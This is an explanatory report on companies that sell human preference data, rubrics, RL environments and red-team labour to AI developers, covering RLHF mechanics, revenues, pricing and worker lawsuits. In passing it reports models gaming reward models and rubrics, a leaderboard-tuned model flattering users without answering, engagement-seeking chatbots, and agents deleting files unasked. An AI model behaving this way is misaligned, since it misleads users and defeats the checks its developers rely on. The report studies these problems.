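# Companies that sell human feedback and training data to AI developers, and whether their work is alignment

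## What the vendors sell and how it trains a model

Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and several dozen smaller companies sell human judgement to the developers of general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These vendors recruit people, mostly as contractors, to write answers, compare answers, draw up marking schemes, build practice tasks or try to make a model misbehave. The industry calls them annotators, though many are now lawyers, doctors or software engineers. Developers use their work to train models, and some of it to test them.

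Developers need this work because the first stage of training leaves a language model poor at answering people. In that stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after only this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an act about internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and most of what the vendors sell is used for it.

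### The five products

The simplest product is the demonstration, in which an annotator reads a request and writes the answer the model should give. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A request might ask for a story about a bear who visits the beach and befriends a seal, and a contractor would write it. OpenAI then trained the model to predict the contractors' text word by word, on about 13,000 prompts. This is the same method as the first stage of training, applied to much better material. Lambert notes that models now write most such examples for other models, except on the hardest problems.

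Preference data relies on the fact that picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a note of which one the annotator preferred. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests doing one quick run-through and deciding which two points matter most. Neither answer is false, and no program could determine which is better, so a person chooses. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per sitting by having annotators rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

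A rubric is a written list of criteria for one task. *Feeding the machine*, a late 2025 feature in The Verge, describes an example from an OpenAI medical benchmark. The user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 further criteria. Criteria can also deduct points. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a Scale project, 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 legal and financial questions, with weights from −10 to +10. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to refine, and people in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run.

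A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated workspace with tasks and an automatic grader, in which a model learns by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, mention an imitation of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks its answer. Mercor's workspaces are more elaborate. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took roles such as partner and analyst, with one member playing the customer, and worked on an invented project for five to ten days. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced, 166 files on average, make up the workspace. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, which requires finding the right share price in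 a valuation model and the right earnings figure in the accounts. Mercor published these workspaces as a test, but workspaces built the same way can also be used for training.

The last product is red-team labour, in which people are paid to try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, for which Anthropic itself recruited 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers chose their own topics and tried to get a chat model to say something harmful. At each turn the model offered two replies and the worker picked the worse one. The project collected 38,961 attacks, some 80% of them from about 50 workers. Anthropic treated the reply the worker did not pick as the preferred one, and used this preference data to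 train a model that scores replies for harmlessness. Vendors sell the same kind of work as a service. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists among Surge's offerings annotators who try to break an agent's safety and security guidelines and then give feedback on how to fix them.

### From preferences to a reward

Developers use preference data to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has already learned to answer questions from demonstrations. They have it produce several answers to each prompt, and annotators record which answers they prefer. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this step.

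Next the developer fits a reward model. This is a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. The scores have to reproduce the annotators' choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

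P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the reward model scores the sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick the sympathetic reply with probability 1/1.22, or about 0.82.

Training then compares the prediction with the annotator's choice. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the annotator picked the sympathetic reply, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.2. If the annotator picked the blunt one, it is −ln 0.18, about 1.7. The correction to the gap between the scores is proportional to 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the less expected choice changes the gap about four and a half times as much. Predictions depend only on the differences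 between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

Annotators disagree with each other, which limits how well training on their judgments can work. For InstructGPT, two annotators made the same choice 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6%. By this measure, a reward model predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator does.

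In the last step, the developer trains the original model against the reward model. The original model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this step, none of which had human labels. The reward model takes the annotators' place and can score as many answers as the developer generates.

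But the reward model has only learned from answers of the kind the starting model gives, and its scores for anything very different are little better than guesses. A model that trains hard enough against it will find answers that it overrates. So the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training score = reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

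The developer chooses β. If β is 0.1, for example, and training has made an answer with a reward of 2.0 a thousand times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69, which leaves 1.31. A plainer answer with a reward of 1.5, whose probability training has not changed, keeps its full 1.5 and so scores higher. Raising the probability of each word by only 3.5% is enough to make a 200-word answer a thousand times as likely.

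Developers usually go round this loop more than once, because the reward model needs comparisons between answers from something close to the current model. Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, Lambert reports. This makes preference data a repeat purchase: last year's pairs describe the habits of last year's model. (A newer family of methods skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, but it needs the same pairs.)

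### When a checklist or a test does the grading

A reward model learns whatever its annotators favoured, including things they would not defend if asked. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale, mentions answer length and formatting quirks. *Feeding the machine* adds flattery, since a model learns to tell users they have made an excellent point far more easily than it learns to check facts. Rubrics and environments replace the question of whether people would like an answer with a list of things to look for.

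In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the arithmetic is short:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A shortened rubric for the unresponsive neighbour could treat the pulse check and CPR as essential, the defibrillator as important and a calm tone as optional, for a total weight of 3.0. An answer that omits only the defibrillator would score 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. A calm answer that mentions none of the three medical steps would score 0.3/3.0, or 0.1, though an anxious reader might well prefer it.

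A language model acting as judge checks the answer against each criterion and returns a yes or a no. The total replaces the reward model's score, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. Gunjal and colleagues point out that their formula includes, as a special case, the method developers use to train models on mathematics and code, where the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant for criteria that name faults, in which an answer earns a criterion's weight by avoiding the fault. Like the reward model's score, the total is a proxy for a good answer, and a model can learn to raise it without doing what the task required.

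How far one can trust the judge depends on what the criteria ask. Vidgen and colleagues compared their judge model with human experts on 747 yes-or-no decisions, mostly about whether a specific figure or finding appeared in the output, and the two agreed on 98.5% of them. Agreement was weaker on open-ended legal and financial questions. Akyürek and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their best judge models reached about 0.60 with the experts, and two experts reached 0.59 with each other. The judge models therefore agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other, but that is not a very firm standard, since the experts' own agreement was only moderate.

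In an environment, the grader can often check the state of the world instead of reading prose. For a programming task, it runs the project's tests to check that those that failed before the model's change now pass and those that passed still do. For a spreadsheet, it compares the result with a reference solution. Surge's CoreCraft environment simulates a customer-support department with over 2,500 entities and 23 software tools, and rewards the model according to rubrics written by experts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports training GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, in this environment. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on tasks it had not seen rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

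For this kind of training, vendors must supply tasks of the right difficulty for the model. The usual algorithm has the model attempt each task several times (16 times in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments) and favours the attempts that score above the rest of the group. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one would discard a task once the rate reached about 70%. As models improve, tasks that were once hard enough become too easy.

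### One order, from instructions to training

Lambert describes a modest order for preference data, which takes about six weeks. The developer decides what behaviour it wants to change, then agrees on written instructions with the vendor that cover corner cases and priorities. These instructions contain the most important decisions in the process. For InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model.

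The vendor then finds people who meet the customer's standard. Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, which gives applicants tests that mimic the job. For PRBench, Scale wanted its legal contributors to have a law degree, and its finance contributors to have a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or six years' experience. OpenAI used its own screening test, which measured how well candidates spotted harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in short supply, and developers have to book them weeks ahead.

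No instructions settle every case, so annotators have to use their own judgment. OpenAI's contractors had to infer what a stranger meant by a request, skip it if they could not tell, and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the training data reflected the crowdworkers' own sense of the word. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than with broader human values.

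Quality control is mainly the vendor's job and much of what the customer pays for. Surge hides quizzes in the work and also reviews it manually. Scale had a second expert edit each PRBench rubric, ran an automated check on the wording, and then had an independent expert review the criteria, 93.9% of which were accepted. Mercor had outsiders redo 96 of its 480 tasks from scratch and found a minor fault in one task in ten. The Scale and Mercor datasets are public showpieces, though, and a rushed private order may well be worse. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while scaling was the main bottleneck in the business, and a researcher asked how anyone makes sure the contractors are "not just using LLMs".

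The vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. Both sides use the first batches to calibrate, and the developer can expect to throw out a larger share of these than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Sometimes the data doesn't help, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

The developer alone decides which batches to use, how strongly to train on them, and whether to use an environment for reinforcement learning, generating examples or testing. Vendors often do not find out what the developer decided. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers divided their use of the company's environments, the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer". A vendor may therefore have no way of knowing how its work affected a model.

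### From microtasks to professionals

The trade in training data is older than chatbots. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, researchers paid thousands of people pennies to label pictures of cats and dogs, and in the early 2010s they used the resulting datasets to help show that machine learning worked. Scale AI, founded in 2016, refined the method for self-driving cars. Crowds of people around the world used its Remotasks platform to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones.

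After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, buyers needed raters with more expertise, because judging medical advice takes medical training, while almost anyone can find a stop sign. Scale and Surge were the two big suppliers of ratings for the new chatbots. Edwin Chen had founded Surge in 2020 after being dismayed by the data that vendors supplied when he worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter. Surge recruited more selectively than Scale and paid better, around $30 an hour according to *Feeding the machine*.

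Brendan Foody and two school friends started Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment company that found software engineers for startups. Early in 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers because AI developers wanted to teach their models to code. When the engineers complained of missed pay, Foody decided to bypass Scale and work directly with the developers. Mercor's worlds for testing agents drew on 256 professionals with an average of almost 13 years' experience, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers.

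Other companies build environments without ever having run a labelling business. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling environments, some of which hire programmers overseas to copy the websites of firms such as DoorDash. The older vendors have since started selling environments too, and by August 2026 Surge was marketing them as its biggest product, according to Contrary Research. Demonstrations and ratings still sell, but the newest work has less to do with how a chatbot talks to people than with whether an agent can do a job.

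### Alignment, capability and alignment research

Judging whether the trade counts as alignment work requires distinguishing alignment, capability and alignment research. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Capability is what a model is able to do, whatever its aims. Alignment research produces general knowledge of how to align models or how to tell whether they are aligned.

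One way to tell alignment problems from capability problems is to ask why a model failed. The raw Llama model produced the president's name but surrounded it with irrelevant text because it had only learned to continue documents, which is an alignment failure. An agent that looks for the right earnings figure but can't identify it, and so returns the wrong ratio, has a capability problem. By this test, the gain from CoreCraft looks mostly like capability, while Anthropic's red-team data was for alignment.

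Many products contain some of each. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files without being asked to in 36 of 30,720 attempts at office tasks. A competent agent can still do that, and it would lose no points under a rubric that lists only what the finished work must contain. Scale's legal rubrics include criteria on disclosing risks and ethical problems, though the product otherwise tests legal skill.

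Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and helping users includes solving their tasks. If "helpful" is read broadly, this definition covers nearly everything the vendors sell, including spreadsheets. A narrower reading, on which alignment concerns what a model aims at and what it refrains from doing, excludes much of what they sell.

Alignment research is easier to identify. The InstructGPT and red-teaming papers qualify because they describe methods and findings that others could use, and Anthropic released its 38,961 attacks for anyone to study. The annotators' choices were an input to that research. A developer can also buy the same kind of choices to make its next product better behaved, but nobody outside the company learns anything about alignment unless the developer publishes something.

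## Revenue, margins and prices

Vendors earn several billion dollars a year from this work, and some have grown more than tenfold in a year. Exact figures are scarce because most vendors are private and publish no accounts, so outsiders rely on chief executives' announcements, leaked documents and analysts' estimates.

The figures that do become public usually make the vendor's business look larger than it is. Most are gross revenue, meaning everything customers pay, including the large share that the vendor passes on to contractors. Many are also run rates, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a vendor's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 million in January to $10 million in December, its run rate at the end of the year is $120 million, but it took in only $66 million. If it pays two-thirds of that to contractors, it keeps $22 million.

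### What Mercor keeps

The Information, a technology news site, saw financial documents in July 2026 showing that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, gives a run rate of $2 billion in June and a gross margin of about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It describes the 70% increase as year-on-year growth, but Mercor's year-on-year growth was much higher, because The Information compared half a year with a full year.

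A run rate of $2 billion means that Mercor took in about $167 million in June. Its average for the first half was about $102 million a month, which is consistent with that figure if revenue rose steeply. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts the run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, or $63 million a month. If revenue had grown from there by 17.5% every month, it would have reached $167 million in June and totaled about $694 million for the half-year. Mercor took in $80 million less, so either much of the growth came late in the half or June was an unusually good month. Mercor had never earned close to $2 billion in a year, and its revenue for the eighteen months from January 2025 through June 2026 was $975 million.

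Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, which for Mercor are mostly contractors' pay. Applied to the revenue figures, the margins give these amounts:

| Period | Gross revenue | Gross margin | Left after direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $361 million | about 27% | about $98 million |
| First half of 2026 | $614 million | between 27% and 33% (assumed) | $166–203 million |
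| June 2026, run rate | $2 billion a year | 33% | $660 million a year |
| End of October 2026, run rate | $3 billion a year (Sacra's estimate) | 33% (assumed) | about $1 billion a year |

These margins roughly match Mercor's payments to contractors, which are about two-thirds of revenue according to 茄子 and 60–70% according to Sacra. Paying out two-thirds would leave almost exactly the 33% margin of the second quarter. The 27% margin of 2025 implies direct costs of 73% of revenue, so contractors may have received a larger share that year, or Mercor may have had other direct costs.

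Companies still have to pay for salaries, offices and software out of what is left. Mercor's chief executive writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on employees' salaries (Foody 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). According to Sacra, Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025 and had positive free cash flow as of early 2026. That profit was tiny compared with its headline revenue.

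Mercor told investors that it expects its gross margin to rise to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach 56%, it would have to cut direct costs from about 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44. Mercor attributes the expected gain to larger scale and a different mix of business. One plausible source is RL environments, which Mercor moved further into by buying a startup called Deeptune in July 2026. A vendor can sell the same environment several times, whereas it has to pay for every hour of a lawyer's grading. Mercor made these forecasts while it was raising money, and they extend four years ahead.

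Mercor's revenue seems to be ahead of plan. The company had forecast a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026, and if Sacra's estimate is right, it had already passed that in October. In November it announced raising $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the valuation of October 2025 and ten times that of February 2025. Part of the money bought shares from employees, but Mercor has not disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). The valuation is less than seven times the October run rate, which looks modest for a company growing this fast, but it is about twenty times what remains of that revenue after direct costs.

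### Surge and Scale

Surge probably had the highest revenue of any vendor in 2024. The Verge's *Feeding the machine*, from December 2025, puts its 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates its "annualized revenue" at $1.2 billion, which may be a run rate from late 2024. If so, the two figures are roughly consistent.

Neither source has a figure for 2025, and without accounts or leaked documents any number for that year is a guess. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Surge was seeking to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of more than $15 billion, and later that month Bloomberg put the valuation at $25 billion or more. These valuations show that investors expected growth, but they are only indirect evidence of how much Surge sold.

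It is also unclear how much of its revenue Surge keeps. It took no outside investment in its first years and has been profitable since its launch, and Sacra calls its gross margins strong without giving a percentage. Sacra counts about 130 employees and 50,000 contractors. Revenue of $1.2 billion is $24,000 per contractor, which at $30 an hour would pay for only 800 hours of work a year even if Surge kept nothing. Most of its contractors must therefore work part-time or for part of the year.

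Figures for Scale's revenue conflict. *Feeding the machine* gives $870 million for 2024, but another figure is over $1.4 billion. For 2025, one figure is about $1 billion and another is about $2 billion.

The lower figure for 2024 fits better with the other reported figures. Scale reportedly expected its revenue to "more than double" to $2 billion in 2025. That would be more than double $870 million, but less than 50% above $1.4 billion. Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports that Scale had its best revenue ever in 2025 and reached a run rate of $1 billion, which is unlikely to describe a record year if revenue had been $1.4 billion the year before.

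The $2 billion for 2025 was a forecast, and there is no good evidence that Scale met it. In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) refers to "over $1B in new business". That usually means signed contracts, some of which bring in revenue only later, so it isn't a revenue figure. Scale's 2025 revenue was most likely near $1 billion.

Even that total overstates what Scale earns from AI developers, because it includes revenue from a second business that builds AI applications for customers such as the Mayo Clinic, BP and the Pentagon. Late in 2025 Scale said that each business was bringing in nine figures. The applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). Scale describes its data business as "now profitable", which suggests that it was losing money until recently. Meta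 paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025, which implied a valuation of about $29 billion.

### Handshake and the newer vendors

Handshake ran a job site for college students and graduates for about ten years before it began selling their expertise to AI developers in early 2025. The Information reported in 2026 that Handshake's gross run rate from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and from $5–10 million a year earlier. At the end of August, chief executive Garrett Lord also put the business at about $1 billion and said $2 billion was already in sight.

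Handshake's AI training business brings in about $1 billion a year, but 60–70% of that goes to its experts, which leaves about $300 million, according to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). The job site brings in a little over $200 million a year. The training business is therefore about five times the size of the job site by gross revenue, but only about one and a half times its size after experts are paid.

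Confusing gross and net revenue may also explain a jump in Handshake's reported revenue. *Feeding the machine* reports a run rate of $150 million in November 2025, but the gross figure for January 2026 was $550 million. Revenue could have grown almost fourfold in two months, or the November figure could have been net of payments to experts, since $150 million is 30% of $500 million.

Snorkel AI used to sell software that helped companies label their own data. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company switched to selling finished datasets, rubrics and environments in 2025 and passed a run rate of $375 million in September 2026. The company says its new service has grown more than 18 times in nearly a year, so it must have started from about $20 million. Micro1, which began by vetting software engineers for hire, grew its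 run rate from $10 million to $100 million during 2025. *Feeding the machine* also describes a surge in demand at Turing, a staffing agency that moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022, but gives no revenue figure.

Some of the newest vendors have few employees but large sales. Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees, four leading American developers as customers and a run rate in the middle eight figures (Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). If that run rate is about $50 million, sales exceed $5 million per employee.

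OOAK, a Paris startup with about 30 staff, said on December 1, 2026 that it had passed a revenue run rate of $100 million. Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, explains that the company annualized its average revenue over the last two months, which is a little more cautious than using the best single month. OOAK's costs are unusual because it buys records instead of hours of work. It licenses emails, chats, documents and code from companies with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into environments. It pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal, and more for rare data. About 70 companies have signed up, so at those prices it has committed between $3.5 million and $70 million. OOAK says it makes a profit on every deal.

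The latest figures for each vendor differ in kind and date, so they do not make a fair ranking:

| Vendor | Revenue | Kind of figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | gross run rate, analyst's estimate | October 2026 | Sacra |
| Surge | $1.2 billion | annualised, analyst's estimate | 2024 | Sacra |
| Scale | $1 billion | run rate, including applications | 2025 | Heath |
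| Handshake | about $1 billion | gross, AI business only | August 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| Snorkel | $375 million | run rate | September 2026 | Deutscher |
| OOAK | $100 million | run rate, two-month average | December 2026 | Dina |
| Micro1 | $100 million | run rate | July 2025 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Halluminate | middle eight figures | run rate | October 2026 | Shao |

Investors are paying for growth that most of these companies have yet to deliver. Snorkel's valuation of $3.5 billion is about nine times its run rate. In *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, Osawa describes a Chinese vendor valued at $1 billion on $30 million in orders, or about 33 times its orders. Valuations in this business have collapsed before. The market value of Appen, an Australian annotation company, fell from more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by the end of 2025.

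### What developers spend in total

The usual estimate for the whole market in 2025 is over $10 billion. *Feeding the machine*, the source of this figure, states that there are "no good statistics" and that the number rests on rough estimates by investors and people in the industry. The vast majority of the money came from about five companies. It is unclear from the estimate whether it covers only payments to vendors or also data licences and the developers' own data teams.

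The vendors' revenue adds up to far less than $10 billion. Mercor's $361 million, Scale's $1 billion or so and Surge's $1.2 billion (its 2024 figure) total about $2.6 billion. The run rates that Handshake and micro1 had announced by late 2025 would add a few hundred million at most. Even if Surge doubled its sales in 2025, the total would be only about $4 billion. The remaining $6 billion would have to come from Turing and dozens of smaller vendors, or from spending that never passes through a vendor. The estimate could be right on a broad definition of the market, but it looks too high as a measure of what developers paid vendors in 2025.

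A figure of that size is easier to believe by late 2026. The 2026 run rates of Mercor, Handshake, Snorkel, OOAK and Halluminate add up to about $4.5 billion. Adding Surge and Scale at their last known levels brings the total to $6.7 billion. That total assumes Surge has not grown since 2024.

Even these sums are smaller than what developers spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. If five companies had shared the estimated $10 billion for 2025 equally, each would have spent $2 billion on data, about a fifth of OpenAI's spending on research computing that year. The proportion is lower for environments alone. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year. Barber and Denain conclude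 that spending on computing will still far exceed spending on environments, even after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

The gap is much narrower for a single task. Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing on each task during reinforcement learning. The task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A developer that saves $1,000 by buying a badly made task may therefore waste about $2,400 of computing. Mechanize has an interest in making this argument, but the risk of wasted computing does help explain why developers pay high prices for careful work.

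### Prices for tasks, environments and exclusive rights

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but that is rare.

The price of an environment depends mostly on how faithfully it copies the original software. The research firm SemiAnalysis put a simple website replica at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack. A computer-use environment can hold hundreds of tasks, so the tasks may easily cost more than the software. Three hundred tasks at $1,000 each would match the price of the Slack replica.

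Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. One researcher at a newer AI company had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said that $1 million or more a quarter was common.

Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment or task as for a copy that competitors can also buy. That premium makes sense because a vendor that sells exclusively gives up its other sales, and with perhaps five big developers to sell to, it could hope for about four or five ordinary sales at most. Exclusivity prevents the buyer's competitors from training on the same tasks.

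Rubrics have no comparable price list, but their price can be roughly estimated from experts' pay. Mercor's experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, and if that is 60–70% of what the customer pays, the customer's price is about $120 to $140 an hour. A rubric that takes ten hours would then cost $1,200 to $1,400, well within the range for tasks. An order for 10,000 rubrics would come to $12–14 million, and one for 100,000 to $120–140 million. Developers presumably get discounts at that volume, and many rubrics must take less than ten hours, but a handful of customers placing orders like these could still spend billions.

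### Hourly pay and the lawsuits

Pay varies widely between vendors. Mercor pays an average of more than $85 an hour because it recruits bankers, doctors and lawyers. *Feeding the machine* gives Surge's pay as $30 an hour, while Sacra gives 30 to 40 cents per working minute, or $18 to $24 an hour. The two figures may describe different kinds of work or different years, but both are far below Mercor's average. Surge advertises Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and Supreme Court litigators among its contributors, but they are very unlikely to be typical of its 50,000 workers.

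A high hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean a high income. Sacra reports that Mercor has paid contractors more than $2 million a day and has over 30,000 of them active each week. At $85 an hour, $2 million pays for about 23,500 hours a day, or between five and six hours a week for each contractor. The result is approximate because those figures may come from different months, but it suggests that most contractors do this work as a sideline.

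Both Surge and Scale face lawsuits in California over how they treat these workers. The suit against Scale alleges wage theft, among other things. The suit against Surge, a proposed class action, alleges that the company misclassified annotators as independent contractors, and seeks the minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks that employees in California have a right to. It also alleges that Surge did not pay for time spent in training and set time limits so tight that workers earned less per hour than the stated rate. For example, if a task pays $30 an hour for up to 40 minutes but takes an hour, the worker earns $20 an hour.

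The outcome of the claims against Surge matters to the whole industry because vendors depend on contractors they pay only when there is work. Sacra warns that rulings against Surge could raise its labour costs substantially and draw attention from regulators elsewhere. The direct effect would be more limited, because the claims rest on California labour law and Surge's contractors work all over the world. Mercor faces separate suits in which five contractors allege that a hack exposed their personal data.

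A rise in labour costs could hurt vendors. Mercor, for example, pays contractors about $67 of every $100 in revenue, according to its accounts, and keeps $33. If reclassification raised the cost of the same work by 10%, Mercor would pay $73.70 and keep $26.30, so its gross profit would fall by about a fifth. A 20% rise would leave it with less than $20. Mercor could try to pass the increase on, and developers that spend far more on computing than on data might accept higher prices. They might also look harder for ways to use fewer people.

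## The case that supplying human judgement is alignment work

Surge, one of the vendors, says that its annotators shape what models aim at, which would make them part of the effort to align AI. In an interview with the online publication Every, *What It Will Mean to Be Human When AI Can Do Everything* (2026), Surge's founder and chief executive, Edwin Chen, called the company "a kind of school for AGI", or artificial general intelligence. In his account, models arrive unformed, like children, and Surge teaches them about humanity. Six months earlier, in Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), he had said that he hated the term "data labeling" and compared the work to raising a child, who has to learn values as well as facts.

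Chen's argument centres on the objective, meaning whatever a developer trains its model to score well on. "You are your objective function," he likes to say. Parents can aim for a high test score or try to raise a particular kind of adult, and success at the second is much harder to measure. Chen says Surge helps developers decide what kind of model they want, then supplies the data to train it and ways to measure progress.

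Chen's favourite example is the time he spent half an hour and 30 drafts having Claude perfect an email that hardly mattered. A model trained to keep people in the app would have suggested still more changes, while Chen wanted one that would tell him to send the email and move on. He told Every that a newer Claude model had since done this after about three turns. All of these models could write a good email, but they differ in what they try to do for the user, so this is an example of alignment rather than capability.

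### Engagement targets and two-second votes

Chen warns that developers often choose a bad objective because it is easy to measure. Product managers see session length fall when a chatbot ends a conversation, so developers have a reason to train models that never do. In 2026 a model that Chen did not name answered his question about Tokyo and then offered him "one weird trick that locals do to stay warm".

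He objects even more strongly to LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two answers and vote for one. Chen says most voters skim for about two seconds and choose whatever looks most impressive, so long answers, bold type, emojis and flattery win. Researchers have told Surge that they can get promoted only by climbing the leaderboard, even though they expect this to make their models less accurate. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tuned for LMArena reached second place. When someone asked it the time, it wrote paragraphs of flattery without answering.

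In *LMArena is a cancer on AI* (2025), Surge AI reports that it checked 500 of the leaderboard's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The 52% is surprisingly high. If every vote picked one of two answers, Surge would have disagreed with about half of them even if they were random, so the actual votes would contain no information about quality as Surge judges it. That may be true, but Surge does not explain how it chose the votes, and it may have checked an unusual sample or counted ties as disagreements.

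Surge AI launched its own leaderboard in May 2026. *Antidote Leaderboard* (2026) describes raters who are experts in the subject, check citations, run code and sometimes spend hours on one answer. They use questions from their own past work, so they often know how things turned out, and they mark answers down for flattery. The aim is to identify the answer a user would still be glad of a month later. Surge does not report how often the raters succeed, and it sells careful rating, so it gains when developers stop trusting free votes. Even so, a rater who took the time to check the cake pan answer would have noticed that it was wrong.

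### How other vendors describe the work

In *The $250K Inverse Scaling Prize and Human-AI Alignment* (2022), published before ChatGPT came out, Surge AI called itself "a human alignment platform" and described alignment as "the fundamental problem of AI". Its blog said its work for Anthropic in 2023 helped produce one of the safest language models in the world. Contrary Research says the company grew out of the idea that people will always have to help make AI "safe, capable, and aligned".

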